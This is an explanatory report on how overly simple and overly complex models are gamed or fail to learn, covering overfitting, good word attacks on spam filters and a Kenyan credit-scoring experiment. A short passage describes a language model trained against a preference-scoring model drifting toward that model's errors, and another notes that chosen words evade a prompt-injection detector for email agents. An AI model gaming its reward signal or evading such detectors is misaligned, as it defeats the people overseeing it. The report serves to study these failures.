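# Models that are too simple and models that are too complex: how each is exploited and how each breaks learning

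## What makes a model simple or complex, and how each kind fails

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function that a computer fits to examples and uses to make predictions about new cases. Models range from formulas with two adjustable numbers to networks with hundreds of billions. A model can have too little flexibility for its job or too much. People, or other programs, can work out which few inputs a very simple model uses and manipulate them. A very flexible model can fit chance patterns in its training data, learn from examples that somebody planted there, or fail to train properly at all. Statisticians have long studied the balance between too little and too much flexibility, mostly assuming that the data do not change in response to the model, but research on the security of machine learning drops that assumption.

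### How a model learns

*SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of attacks on machine learning and defences against them, uses the example of a program that sorts software files into malicious and benign. The program describes each file by a list of numbers, called features, such as its size or how often it calls certain system functions. The model is a formula that turns the features into an answer, and its adjustable numbers are called parameters. Training starts from files that someone has already labelled. The computer measures how far the model's answers are from the labels, averages these errors into one number, the training loss, and searches for parameter values that make it small.

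The usual search method is gradient descent, which repeatedly computes the slope of the loss and moves each parameter downhill by the slope times a chosen step size. For example, a model might have a single parameter w that multiplies its input by w, and a single training example with input 2 and correct output 6. The loss is (2w − 6)², and its slope is 8w − 24. Starting from w = 0 with a step size of 0.1, w goes to 2.4, then 2.88, then 2.976, approaching the correct value of 3. With a step size of 0.3, it goes to 7.2, then −2.88, then about 11.2, overshooting by more each time. So even a one-parameter model can diverge in training if the step size is too large. Training a large network follows the same procedure, with billions of slopes computed at each step.

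A model with a low training loss may still do poorly on examples it was not trained on. Practitioners therefore set aside some labelled examples, called held-out data or a test set, and measure the finished model's error on them.

### Three things called complexity

The word "complexity" covers at least three things, which come apart in practice.

A model's capacity is the range of functions it could represent. Capacity grows with the number of parameters, the number of features and, in a neural network (a model that passes its input through successive layers of simple calculations), the number of layers, or depth. The complexity of the learned function is how intricate the rule produced by training is. *Model Complexity of Deep Learning* (2021), a survey, makes the same distinction, using the terms expressive capacity and effective complexity. The task has its own complexity, which is that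 of the rule the model has to learn. Whatever the model's size, the rule for whether a file is larger than ten megabytes is easy, and the rule for whether it is malicious is hard.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) trained large image networks on pictures that each combined a handwritten digit with a photograph. Either half was enough to predict the label. The networks had ample capacity to learn from the photographs, but they relied entirely on the digits, and randomising the photographs did not affect their performance. Models that were complex by parameter count had therefore learned a rule based on one feature, and anyone could fool them by changing only the digit. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias, and *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) names it as a possible reason why image networks often rely on texture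 rather than shape.

The claim that "complex models are harder to game" is therefore ambiguous, because "complex" can describe a model's capacity or the function it has learned. The digit-reading networks are a counterexample to the claim about capacity, and counting parameters can't settle the claim about the learned function.

### Ten points and three curves

A small example illustrates the classical account of too little and too much capacity. In *Overfitting using higher order linear regression*, a student's worked notebook, Mandrekar generated twenty points from one full wave of a sine curve, running between −1 and 1, with random noise added to each point. Mandrekar then fitted polynomials to ten of the points and tested them on the other ten. A polynomial is a sum of powers of x, each with its own coefficient. A straight line stops at the first power and a cubic at the third. The error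 here is the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the curve and the points.

| Curve | Coefficients | Error on the ten old points | Error on the ten new points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Cubic | 4 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Ninth degree | 10 | about 0 | 5,446 |

The line cannot bend with the wave, so it fits both the training points and new points badly. The cubic can bend twice, which is roughly enough to follow the wave. The ninth-degree polynomial has ten coefficients for ten points, so it can pass through every point exactly, fitting the noise as well. To do this it needs coefficients of alternating sign, some in the hundreds of millions. The resulting large terms cancel at the ten training points but may not cancel anywhere else.

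The figure of 5,446 depends on where the points happen to fall. A calculation from the coefficients that Mandrekar prints shows that nearly all of the error comes from a single new point, at x = 0.004. The leftmost training point is at 0.121, and to the left of it the curve climbs to about 17,000. Lukoševičius (2017) drew different points from the same wave and got an error of about 1,351 for the ninth degree.

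A course page with more data, EPFL's *Polynomial regression*, gives a less freakish picture. It uses fifty points from a wavier curve, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. Error on the training points falls with every added degree. Error on new points reaches its lowest value, 0.109, near degree eight and climbs steeply from degree fourteen. This is overfitting: the model has fitted accidents of its training data, so its error on new data is much higher than on old. (In very large networks the error on new data can rise with capacity and then fall a second time, which the classical account does not predict.)

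The ninth-degree polynomial does worse than the cubic even though it includes every cubic as a special case, with its six highest coefficients equal to zero. Minimising the training loss doesn't produce a cubic, because the wild curve has a lower loss.

Regularisation supplies the missing preference. The term covers any pressure in training toward simpler or smoother functions, and the commonest form adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

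training loss + λ × (sum of the squared coefficients)

Here λ is a number that the practitioner chooses. *1.1 Example*, a notebook that fits a ninth-degree polynomial to ten evenly spaced points from the same sine wave, shows how λ affects the coefficients. Without a penalty, the largest coefficient is about 28,000. With λ at roughly 0.000000015, it drops to about 1,400 and the curve follows the wave again. With λ at 1, no coefficient exceeds 0.41 and the curve is too flat to follow the wave. The polynomial has ten coefficients in all three fits, so its nominal capacity stays the same even though the function it learns goes from wild to nearly flat.

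More data also prevents overfitting. In the same notebook, a hundred training points were enough to stop the ninth-degree polynomial from overfitting without a penalty. Whether a model is too complex depends on how much data it has and how it is fitted.

### Bias, variance and noise

Statisticians have an exact formula for what goes wrong in these fits. Suppose the true curve is f, and each observation is y = f(x) + noise, where the noise averages zero and has variance σ². Imagine drawing many different training sets and fitting the same kind of model to each. Call one such fit g, and write ḡ(x) for the average of all the fits at the point x. The expected squared error on a new observation at x is then

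E(y − g(x))² = (f(x) − ḡ(x))² + E(g(x) − ḡ(x))² + σ²

To derive this, we split the error y − g(x) into three parts: the noise, the gap between f and the average fit, and the gap between the average fit and this particular one. When we square their sum, the cross terms average to zero because the new noise is independent of the fit and the individual fits' deviations from their average have mean zero.

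The first term on the right is the squared bias, the error that remains after averaging the fits over all possible training sets. A straight line has a large bias on a sine wave, and more data will not remove it. The second term is the variance, which measures how much the fit changes from one training set to the next. The ninth-degree polynomial has little bias but very high variance, so a new draw of ten noisy points gives a very different curve. The last term is noise, which no model can remove.

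In EPFL's results, a well-chosen degree gives an error of 0.109, or 0.0119 when squared. Noise accounts for 0.0100 of that, which leaves 0.0019 for bias and variance together. This split is approximate because the formula describes an average over many training sets, and these results come from one.

The formula takes the new observations as given. It has no term for somebody who picks x after seeing g.

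### Evasion, poisoning and gaming

A test set predicts future performance only if future inputs come from the same source as the test examples, in the same proportions. Papernot and colleagues point out that most attacks on machine learning break this condition, either during training or when the model is in use.

Evasion is an attack that alters the inputs given to a finished model. The writer of a malicious program might pad it with harmless code until the classifier labels it safe. Poisoning is an attack that alters the data a model is trained on, for instance by slipping in mislabelled files. Gaming means changing a model's inputs to get a better decision without changing what the model is meant to measure. It is broader than evasion and need not be illegal. For example, a student might pad an essay because the grading program gives longer essays higher scores.

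Papernot and colleagues, generalising a model by Hardt and colleagues, treat such situations as a game with two moves. The defender publishes a classifier, and the other player then changes the features if the better decision is worth the effort, which depends on how far the features move. Simple models look vulnerable in this game. Suppose the grading program gives one point for every fifty words and five for every reference. A student who is ten points short can write five hundred words of padding or invent two references, whichever is easier. If the grade depended on a hundred features in combination, the student would have more to find out and probably more to change. But a model with a million inputs also offers a million places to make a small change, and many small changes can add up.

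An adversary here is any person or process, with or without intentions, that searches for inputs on which the model errs in the adversary's favour. Suppose engineers train a language model to produce answers that score highly with a second model, which was trained on human preference judgements. If a thousand candidate answers are equally good, and the scoring model's errors on them are random with a standard deviation of 1, the top-scoring answer will score about 3.2 points too high on average, despite being no better than the rest. An optimiser that repeats this kind of selection over many training steps moves steadily toward the scoring model's mistakes, because an overestimate raises the score just as a real improvement does. Defenders use the same mechanism in a family of training methods that Papernot and colleagues describe, where one search alters each training example, within a set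 limit, to raise the loss, while another adjusts the parameters to lower it.

The score in this example is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

### The rule of thumb

This report tests the rule of thumb that simple models get gamed and complex models break. Papernot and colleagues come close to this rule when they conclude that an adversary can exploit the places where a simple class of models cannot be accurate, and that a richer class can close those gaps if one deals with overfitting.

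Their example is a model that can only draw straight lines, used to separate two kinds of points on a plane with a curved border between them. In a corner where few points fall, the line is badly wrong, but this barely raises the test error because the corner contributes so few examples. An adversary can submit points only from that corner. Collecting more data there does not help if no straight line can follow the border.

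They also prove a lower bound on expected loss. An attack is effective by an amount α if the best model in the class, even when chosen with the attack in mind, has an expected loss on attacked data that is α higher than the best model's loss on ordinary data. If an attacker turns up with probability q, every model in the class has an expected loss of at least the ordinary loss plus qα. For example, if the ordinary error rate is 5%, the attack adds 30 percentage points and an attacker turns up one time in five, the error rate is at least 11%. Their second theorem is that a richer class of models can get below that bound by some amount β. But it assumes that the richer class beats the simple one by at least β on every possible distribution of data, which is close to assuming the conclusion. It also assumes plentiful data and an attacker who keeps using the attack designed for the simple class,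 so the guarantee no longer holds if the attacker finds one that is effective against the richer class.

So the theory supports the rule only under conditions that may not hold, and the rest depends on the case. There are four kinds of case, because a model can be too simple or too complex, and it can fail by being exploited or by breaking learning.

| | Exploited once in use | Broken in learning |
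|---|---|---|
| **Simple model** | A word-based spam filter that ordinary words defeat; a credit score whose rule the borrowers know | A straight line fitted to a wave; a small image classifier that fails to learn when its training includes an adversary |
| **Complex model** | A deep image classifier that errs after tiny changes to the pixels; a learned simulator whose errors an agent exploits | A large network that memorises wrong labels or planted examples; a deep network whose training diverges |

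Poisoning belongs in the right-hand column because the damage happens during training, even though an adversary causes it. If the rule of thumb were strictly true, the top right and bottom left cells would be empty, but all four cells have real cases. The rule therefore describes at most a tendency, which may depend on which of the three kinds of complexity a person has in mind.

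## Spam filters beaten by adding ordinary words

The statistical spam filters of the early 2000s were large models for their time, with hundreds of thousands of parameters, one for each word or other feature of an email. But they were simple and easy to game because they only added these parameters together. Spammers got past them by putting ordinary words into their messages, which researchers call a good word attack.

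### A score that is a sum

A naive Bayes filter begins by counting how often each word occurs in labelled spam and in labelled legitimate mail. To judge a new message, it treats the words as independent pieces of evidence. (The assumption is naive because words like "mortgage" and "rate" tend to turn up together.) The odds that the message is spam are then a product with one ratio for each word, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

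score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + the sum, over the words, of log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

Here P(word | spam) is the share of spam messages that contain the word. The filter blocks messages that score above a threshold. A word's weight is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail.

Like naive Bayes, a maximum entropy filter (also called logistic regression) adds up word weights and compares the total with a threshold. But naive Bayes computes each word's weight from that word's own frequencies, while maximum entropy training adjusts all the weights together until the filter's answers match the labels as closely as possible.

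Suppose a spam message contains two words that are each twenty times as common in spam as in legitimate mail. Each adds the natural logarithm of 20, about 3.0, to the message's score, so if half of all mail is spam, the score is 6.0. If the threshold is 1, the filter blocks the message. The spammer then adds three words that are each ten times as common in legitimate mail, as "meeting" might be in an office. Each adds about −2.3, so the score falls to −0.9 and the message gets through. Enough words with negative weights will offset any positive total. Because a word has the same weight in every message, words that help one spam message get through will also help others.

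### How many words it takes

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured the attack on naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters. They trained the filters on 500,000 messages labelled by volunteer Hotmail users, and kept just under 290,000 features after dropping the rarest. They set each filter's threshold so that it wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that they attributed partly to labelling errors. At that setting, the maximum entropy filter let through 31% less spam than naive Bayes.

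To make the two filters comparable, each one's weights were rescaled so that the median blocked spam scored exactly 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights total −1 therefore gets half of the blocked spam past the filter. The most negative weight in the naive Bayes filter was −0.1329, so a spammer would need at least eight words. In the maximum entropy filter it was −0.6346, so the minimum was two. Few words have weights this negative. With words of average negative weight, a spammer would need 42 against naive Bayes (−0.0243 per word) and 44 against maximum entropy (−0.0229 per word).

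The more accurate filter, maximum entropy, was probably more vulnerable to single words because of how it learns. Naive Bayes bases each word's weight only on that word's own frequencies and counts overlapping evidence more than once, so its decisions depend on many words. Maximum entropy corrects for the overlap, and training can give a word a large weight if that word settles cases the others leave uncertain. The filter then classifies more messages correctly, but its decisions depend heavily on a few words.

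A spammer still has to find those words. The table shows how many added words it takes to get half of the blocked spam past each filter, using the best source of text for that filter. The number of test messages is in brackets.

| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | backfires | backfires |
| Most frequent in ordinary English | 898 | 845 |
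| Frequent in ordinary English, rare in spam | 112 | 149 |
| First good words found by testing | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best good words found by testing | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Adding random words made messages look more like spam, because most email was by then spam and much of that spam already contained random words. The best method without feedback was to compare public text with an archive of spam and pick words that were common in the public text but rare in the spam.

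That comparison is nearly the same calculation that naive Bayes uses to set its weights, so a spammer with similar text gets roughly the same list of words as the filter. It is a poorer guide to maximum entropy's weights, which depend on all the other words too. Naive Bayes was therefore somewhat easier to defeat without testing words against the filter, even though its most damaging words had less effect. With a list from Reuters news articles, a spammer needed 112 words against naive Bayes and 735 against maximum entropy.

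The ranking reverses when spammers can see which messages get through. They can then take a message that the filter only just blocks, try adding different words, and keep the words that get it through. Finding the best word lists took more than 60,000 tests. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 tests reasonable for getting ten million messages delivered, but said even 10,000 might be too many if the filter guards only a thousand accounts.

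Lowd and Meek also proved, in *Adversarial Learning* (2005), that such a search always works against a filter that adds up yes-or-no features. If every change to a message counts equally, the attacker can find a disguise that uses less than twice the minimum number of changes, and the number of tests grows only as a polynomial in the number of features. The attacker starts from a message that gets through and counts every difference from the original spam as a change. The attacker then drops any change that proves unnecessary and replaces any two changes with one if the message still gets through. When no such step remains, every unused change lowers the spam score by less than any two of the changes in use combined, so the smallest possible disguise must have more than half as many changes.

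Paul Graham, a programmer who popularised Bayesian filtering, argued in 2002 that spammers could not guess the best good words, because these are the names of a person's friends and terms from that person's work. Graham-Cumming (2006) quotes this argument in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* and describes his own attacks on a personal filter. Adding random words got only 0.04% of the messages delivered. But when each message included a hidden remote image that let the sender detect its arrival, 10,000 messages to one user were enough to identify a small set of words that worked. The Hotmail filters served all users alike, so the low word counts there do not refute Graham, and a personal filter probably takes the spammer more effort to beat. Blocking remote images cuts off this feedback, but an attack based on word frequencies does not need it.

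Regularisation, which penalises large weights, also helps a little. When Lowd and Meek made the penalty in the maximum entropy filter ten times as strong, the spammer needed 60% to 100% more words. The filter was still easier to beat with test messages than naive Bayes was, and they expected even stronger penalties to reduce its accuracy on ordinary mail.

### Filtering as a game

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) tried to build a model of the spammer into the filter. In their game, the spammer earns 20 points for each spam message delivered and loses 1 point for each added word, so adding up to 20 words can be worthwhile. The spammer adds the fewest words needed to get past the filter.

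The cheapest disguise leaves a trace. A spammer who stops adding words as soon as the message passes leaves it just under the threshold, where removing any one of the added words would put it back over. The filter that Dalvi and colleagues designed looks for messages like this. For each message x′ that arrives, it replaces the usual probability of seeing x′ as spam with

P(x′ | spam, disguised) = the sum of P(x | spam) over every spam message x that the spammer would turn into x′

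The sum includes x′ itself if the spammer would have sent it unaltered. The rest of the calculation is ordinary naive Bayes.

The test used mail from a linguistics mailing list, with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages when the spammer left them unchanged and all 481 when the spammer added words. The adversary-aware filter missed 93 of the messages with added words and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the adversary-aware filter missed 164 messages and the ordinary filter missed 408.

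These figures depend on strong assumptions. The spammer knows every weight in the original filter but does not suspect that the filter has changed, and the filter's designers know exactly what the spammer loses by using each disguise and how the spammer will choose one. Lowd and Meek called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic. The formula also implies that a spammer can escape by padding a message slightly more than necessary, because the message then no longer sits just under the threshold. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, the filter's results kept alternating between two levels.

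### Retraining on the disguised spam

Frequent retraining was the only remedy that Lowd and Meek found effective. To test it, they added words from a list of 1,000 to each spam message until it got through, giving up after 100 words. With the best lists, the attack reduced the amount of spam blocked by 87% for naive Bayes and 99.9% for maximum entropy. They then retrained both filters with 5,000 additional messages containing disguised spam, and gave these messages extra weight. On a fresh set of disguised messages, the amount of spam each filter blocked was within 1.4% of what it had been before the attack. When spammers overuse a good word, it becomes common in spam, and retraining removes its negative weight.

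But the fresh messages carried words from the same list as the retraining messages. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge got similar results from a similar test in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* (2008). When they added ten good words to half of the training spam, the share of heavily padded spam that logistic regression caught rose by 32%. With thirty words, padding began to count against a message. They pointed out that this helps only if the next attack uses the same words as the last. Lowd and Meek had assumed, and said they hoped, that a filter's owners could retrain faster than spammers could find new lists.

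### Changing how the score combines its evidence

Jorgensen and colleagues wanted a filter that would not need constant retraining. Theirs splits each email into parts, estimates the probability that each part is legitimate, and multiplies:

P(email is legitimate) = P(part 1 is legitimate) × P(part 2 is legitimate) × …

The method is called multiple-instance learning because one label covers a collection of instances. Here the instances are the parts of an email, and a single spam part makes the whole email spam. The email's probability of being legitimate is the product of its parts' probabilities, and since none of these is greater than 1, adding another part can never raise it. If the sales pitch has a 5% chance of being legitimate, the email has at most a 5% chance, however innocent the rest looks.

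Separating the pitch from the padding is difficult. The most successful version sorted an email's words into those typical of spam, those typical of legitimate mail and neutral ones. Jorgensen and colleagues tested it on a public collection of 36,674 emails, adding 500 good words to half of the spam. The share of spam it caught fell only from 96.3% to 92.7%. For logistic regression, the share fell from 98.6% to 56.7%, and for naive Bayes from 98.4% to 50.0%, about what one would expect if nearly all of the padded half got through. For a version that cut each email in the middle, the share fell to 67.3%, and to 50.6% when the good words were scattered through the message.

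Logistic regression trained only on spam-like words was immune to the attack, but it caught at most 72% of spam because it ignored words typical of legitimate mail, which help distinguish the two. In an extreme test of the three-group filter, the attacker knew the training mail and the chosen features, and put every good word into every spam message. The filter then caught 74% of spam, compared with 6% for ordinary logistic regression, but nearly a quarter of what it blocked was legitimate. Jorgensen and colleagues considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes.

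Adding ordinary words can also get spam past compression-based filters. Such a filter has one statistical model of spam and one of legitimate mail, each of which predicts the next character from the few before it. It assigns a message to whichever model predicts it better, and so would compress it into less space. Because the filter reads characters in context, misspellings like "vi@gra" affect it less, and the effect of a word depends on what surrounds it. In tests by Jorgensen and colleagues, adding 500 good words still cut the share of spam caught to 62.7% when the filter read the first 10,000 bytes of each message. The filter did better at its default setting, but perhaps only because it stopped reading after 2,500 bytes and missed some of the added words.

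Burago and Lowd (2015), in *Automated Attacks on Compression-Based Classifiers*, designed an attack specifically for compression-based spam filters. They assumed the spammer had samples of spam and legitimate mail similar to the filter's training data. From these samples they built a random text generator that favours character sequences more common in legitimate mail than in spam. They appended its output to each spam message until the message passed the filter, and every message eventually did. The median message needed 8% more text (the mean was 11%), compared with 70% when the added text merely imitated legitimate mail.

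They also varied the number of preceding characters that the models use, from three to ten. This gives the filter far more parameters, but the median amount of added text went from 8% to 7%, so the larger models were no safer. The filter's formula explains why. Its score is the average, over all the characters in a message, of

log [P(character | preceding characters, spam) / P(character | preceding characters, legitimate)]

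This filter uses short strings instead of words, which gives it more features, but it still adds up fixed weights. Text at the end of a message contributes its own negative terms to the sum and leaves the earlier terms unchanged.

### Current filters

Developers still build detectors that add up weights, and these still have the old weakness. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) describes one that protects language-model email assistants from messages containing malicious instructions. Padding attacks with random legitimate email did not reduce the share it caught, but adding words chosen for their strongly negative weights did.

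Neural filters can represent rules other than sums of word weights, and some resist manipulation better. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) compared filters for text messages after attackers had altered the wording or the characters. BERT, a language model from 2018, resisted visible changes best. The accuracy of three older kinds of model fell below 20% under every attack. Two of these, random forests and LightGBM, combine many decision trees rather than simply adding up word weights. A more complex model is therefore not automatically safer, at least when an attacker can disguise the words it relies on. The neural filters in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025), including a compact version of BERT, were accurate on ordinary mail, but all lost accuracy when the researchers altered characters, words or sentences.

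Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, trained BERT and GPT-2 (a language model from 2019) to recognise spam, then tested them on spam with good words added. They chose the words by attacking a different, simpler filter. On one collection of business email, the models normally missed about 1% of spam, but they missed all of it when eleven good words were added to the start of each message. When the words came after the first sentence, the models missed between 27% and 53% of spam across two collections of email. When the words came at the end, the models usually missed only a few percent more than normal.

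The filters' short input limit could explain at least part of this pattern, which Tang and Li attribute to the way language models use early context. Their filters read only the first 32 tokens (words or fragments of words) of each message. Eleven unusual words at the start could fill most of that space and push the spam out of view, and words at the end of a long message would never reach the model. The experiment shows that good words chosen against one filter can also work against another, but it gives little evidence of how a current language model would fare if it read the whole email.

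Two 2026 tests on phishing, fraudulent email that tries to obtain passwords or money, suggest that how a filter combines evidence matters more than its size. In *PhishSigma++* (2026), detection collapsed in filters that relied heavily on the text as legitimate text made up more of each message. The detection rate of a model based on the relations among items in an email fell by less than one percentage point. That model counts cues such as urgency and requests for credentials up to a cap, and added text does not reduce the count. *CyberCane* (2026) tested a filter that compares each email with known attacks. When legitimate text was added to double the length of each phishing email, the filter kept between 31% and 90% of its detection rate if it scored the email as a whole, and between 83% and 94% if it scored each segment separately. Adding twice as much padding made almost no further difference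 to the segmented version, because the phishing segments were unchanged.

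## A credit-scoring experiment in Kenya: people who know the rule

Spammers have to find out which words get a message past a filter, but a lender, a school or a welfare office may tell people how it will judge them, because a regulation requires it or the public expects it. Three researchers ran a field experiment in Nairobi to measure how much worse a simple scoring rule performs when people know it. They also tested whether an equally simple rule performs better in that situation if its designers allow for gaming from the start.

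### Rules that people can read

Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school might use the number of books in a household to choose among applicants. But parents who know the rule can buy books that nobody will read, as Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues point out in *Strategic Classification* (2015).

Their game is the original version of the two-move game that Papernot and colleagues generalised. The first player is an institution that accepts or rejects applicants. Its decision is correct if it matches what the applicant deserved based on their features before any changes. Acceptance counts as 1 and rejection as −1, so a rejected applicant gains 2 by being accepted and will make any change that leads to acceptance and costs less than that.

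Suppose a school wants to admit families who own at least 100 books, and each extra book costs a family 0.02. If the school publishes a threshold of 100, a family with one book will buy 99 more for 1.98 and get in. If it publishes 199 instead, a family with 100 books will still buy 99, but a family with 99 would have to spend 2 and won't. The school's decisions are right again, though many deserving families have paid for books they did not want. This works only because books cost every family the same. If some families can borrow books from a relative, no threshold separates families who own at least 100 books from those who don't.

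How hard it is to find a good rule depends on the costs of changing features. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for cases like the books, where the cost of a change is the value of the new features minus the value of the old ones. For costs in general, they proved that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it in a reasonable time on large problems. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result to rules that are only locally optimal, which no efficient algorithm can find if a standard assumption in complexity theory holds.

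Hardt and colleagues argue that keeping the rule secret is not a reliable alternative, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from the decisions, as spammers do by sending test messages.

### How far people move

The response is easy to calculate if the rule is linear. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, assume that each person has a natural level n of some behaviour, such as making ten calls a week, and that moving to another level x costs ½c(x − n)². Small changes are then cheap and large ones increasingly expensive. If the rule pays β for each unit of the behaviour, the person chooses x to maximise

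βx − ½c(x − n)²

The slope of this expression is β − c(x − n), which is zero at x = n + β/c. People therefore shift their behaviour by the weight divided by the cost. With several behaviours, the same calculation gives

x = n + C⁻¹β

where β is now the list of weights and C is a table of costs. The diagonal of C holds the cost of changing each behaviour, and the other entries record whether changing one behaviour makes another cheaper or more expensive to change.

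If everyone shifted their behaviour by the same amount, every score would rise equally and the designer could subtract the difference. The damage comes from differences in people's ability to game the rule. If a person with gaming ability γ shifts by γβ/c, their score rises by β times that, or γβ²/c, so differences in γ add noise to the scores in proportion to β²/c. Halving the weight β cuts this noise to a quarter but cuts the useful signal from the behaviour only to half. A designer should therefore reduce the weights on behaviours that are easy to fake, but need not always remove them.

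Björkegren and colleagues build this response into training. An ordinary linear rule minimises the average of (y − α − β·n)², where y is the right decision and α is a constant. Their manipulation-aware rule minimises the average of

(y − α − β·(n + C⁻¹β))²

over the people in the training data and over the estimated range of gaming abilities. The weights appear twice because they determine both the score and the behaviour that goes into it.

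Gaming can even improve predictions if the people who deserve higher scores find it easier, because gaming then helps to identify them. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) simulates this case in its online appendix. The squared loss of an ordinary rule fell from 24.6 in training to 20.5 in use, and the aware rule's loss was 10.4. When the deserving people found gaming harder, the ordinary rule's loss rose to 80.1 and the aware rule's was 29.5.

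### An app modelled on digital credit

Digital lenders in Kenya use machine learning to turn records of how people use their phones into credit scores. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023) reports that borrowers have learned which behaviours raise their credit limits, and that several lenders cut back after people manipulated their scores. It cites a Bloomberg article's account of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule and took $30,000 in a day.

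Financial regulations kept the researchers from making real loans, so they built an app that paid people for appearing to have a certain characteristic and gave it to 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. The app recorded more than a thousand features of phone use, such as the number of calls, the timing of texts and the battery level. The team began the project in 2018. They registered the design in advance with the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economic experiments. An early version of the paper had the more confident title *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020).

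Participants received a new challenge each week. In control weeks they got a fixed payment whatever they did, so the researchers could observe their normal behaviour. In other weeks the app offered a random amount for one behaviour, for example 3 Kenyan shillings (about 3 US cents) for each text sent in the evening. The researchers used these offers to estimate the cost of changing each behaviour. In the final stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it guessed that they were, for example, high earners.

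The guess came from one of two linear rules, each with at most three features. The standard rule used LASSO, a common method that penalizes the absolute size of the weights and so sets many to exactly zero. The other rule was manipulation-aware and used the same kind of penalty. The researchers told some participants only what the app was trying to guess. They gave others the formula in plain language, with sliders that showed how much any pattern of phone use would earn.

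### What each behaviour cost to fake

Björkegren and colleagues estimate the cost c, in cents per squared unit of behaviour, at 0.035 for texts sent, 0.48 for calls made and 1.11 for calls received. An offer of one cent per unit should therefore produce about 29 extra texts a week, two extra calls made or one extra call received. The cost is 92 for day-to-day variation in the number of texts, so the same offer should have almost no effect on it.

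This suggests that complex features are harder to game than simple ones, even in a linear rule. But the difference may have more to do with participants' understanding than with the effort required. Sending three or four extra texts on the busiest day of the week would raise the standard deviation of daily texts by about one. At the estimated cost of a text, this would cost less than half a cent, yet the estimate for the standard deviation implies 46 cents. Many participants probably did not see how to raise it. In focus groups, the researchers had found that people struggled with decimals and complicated calculations. A program that can compute a standard deviation would not have this problem. The estimation method also pulls weak responses toward zero, which raises the highest cost estimates further.

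The assumed cost structure fits the data only roughly. Participants' behaviour changed approximately in proportion to the payment, as the formula implies, but they reacted less to penalties than to rewards. The researchers also set every off-diagonal entry of C to zero because they could not estimate most of them precisely, though some were probably not zero. For example, when the app paid for missed incoming calls, people also sent more texts. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that these texts may have asked contacts to call.

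People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

### The price of disclosure

The standard rule for income started at 301 shillings, added 0.625 for each call made and 0.065 for each text received, and subtracted 0.395 for each text sent. By the formula for the response, an average person should respond by sending about 11 fewer texts a week (0.395 divided by 0.035). The aware rule added nearly as much for each call (0.542) but subtracted only 0.107 for each text sent, which should lead to about three fewer texts a week. It subtracted another 0.121 for each text sent or received in the evening, and did not use the total number of texts received.

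Participants who did not know the formula were poor at guessing it. Across all the challenges, only 38.5% of their estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction the formula rewarded, compared with 75.4% for participants who knew it.

The next table shows the typical error in the payments, measured as the root mean square difference between what the app paid and what it should have paid given the person's true characteristics. The errors are averaged over eight characteristics, including income, marital status and performance on a non-verbal intelligence test. The figures come from the appendix by Björkegren and colleagues.

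| | Formula secret | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule (LASSO) | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Manipulation-aware rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure made the standard rule's error 23% larger. Björkegren and colleagues put the corresponding figure for the aware rule at 9.3%, but this compares the disclosed aware rule with the secret standard rule. It is the right comparison for a lender that now relies on secrecy and is thinking of switching to an aware rule and publishing it. Compared with its own error in secret, the aware rule got 11% worse. (The 2023 version of the paper gave 17% and 6%, which the later figures replace.)

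Both rules were linear and had at most three features, so simplicity can't explain why the standard rule's performance fell more. It fell more because of which behaviours the rule used and how heavily it weighted them.

When the rules were disclosed, the aware rule's advantage across the eight characteristics together was 51 cents, which was statistically significant (p = 0.021). For income alone, the advantage was 19 cents. That figure is based on fewer than a hundred weekly observations for each rule and could easily be due to chance.

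How much disclosure increases error is less certain than the advantage of the aware rule. Some participants had earlier been paid for the same behaviours that the final rules used, which could have taught them how to respond. Björkegren and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison without those participants. The disclosed aware rule still did better than the disclosed standard rule, with an error of $4.11 against $4.68. But the standard rule had a higher error, $5.12, when it was secret. That figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 45 cents, so it is not evidence that disclosure helps, but the 23% does depend on which participants are counted.

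The choice of characteristics probably also favoured the aware method. The researchers preferred characteristics for which the two rules differed noticeably, a criterion they added after registering the design. They acknowledge that this tends to select rules that are more sensitive to manipulation than usual.

Even without gaming, ten phone behaviours explained only about 3% of the variation in income or in intelligence scores (an R² of about 0.03). Björkegren and colleagues attribute this to their sample, which was small, fairly uniform and observed for a short time. Explaining 3% of the variation reduces the typical error by about 1.5%, so for these two characteristics, paying everyone the same amount would have been almost as accurate. A 9% rise in error would more than cancel the benefit of the data. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how the two rules compare than of what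 disclosure would cost a lender with good data.

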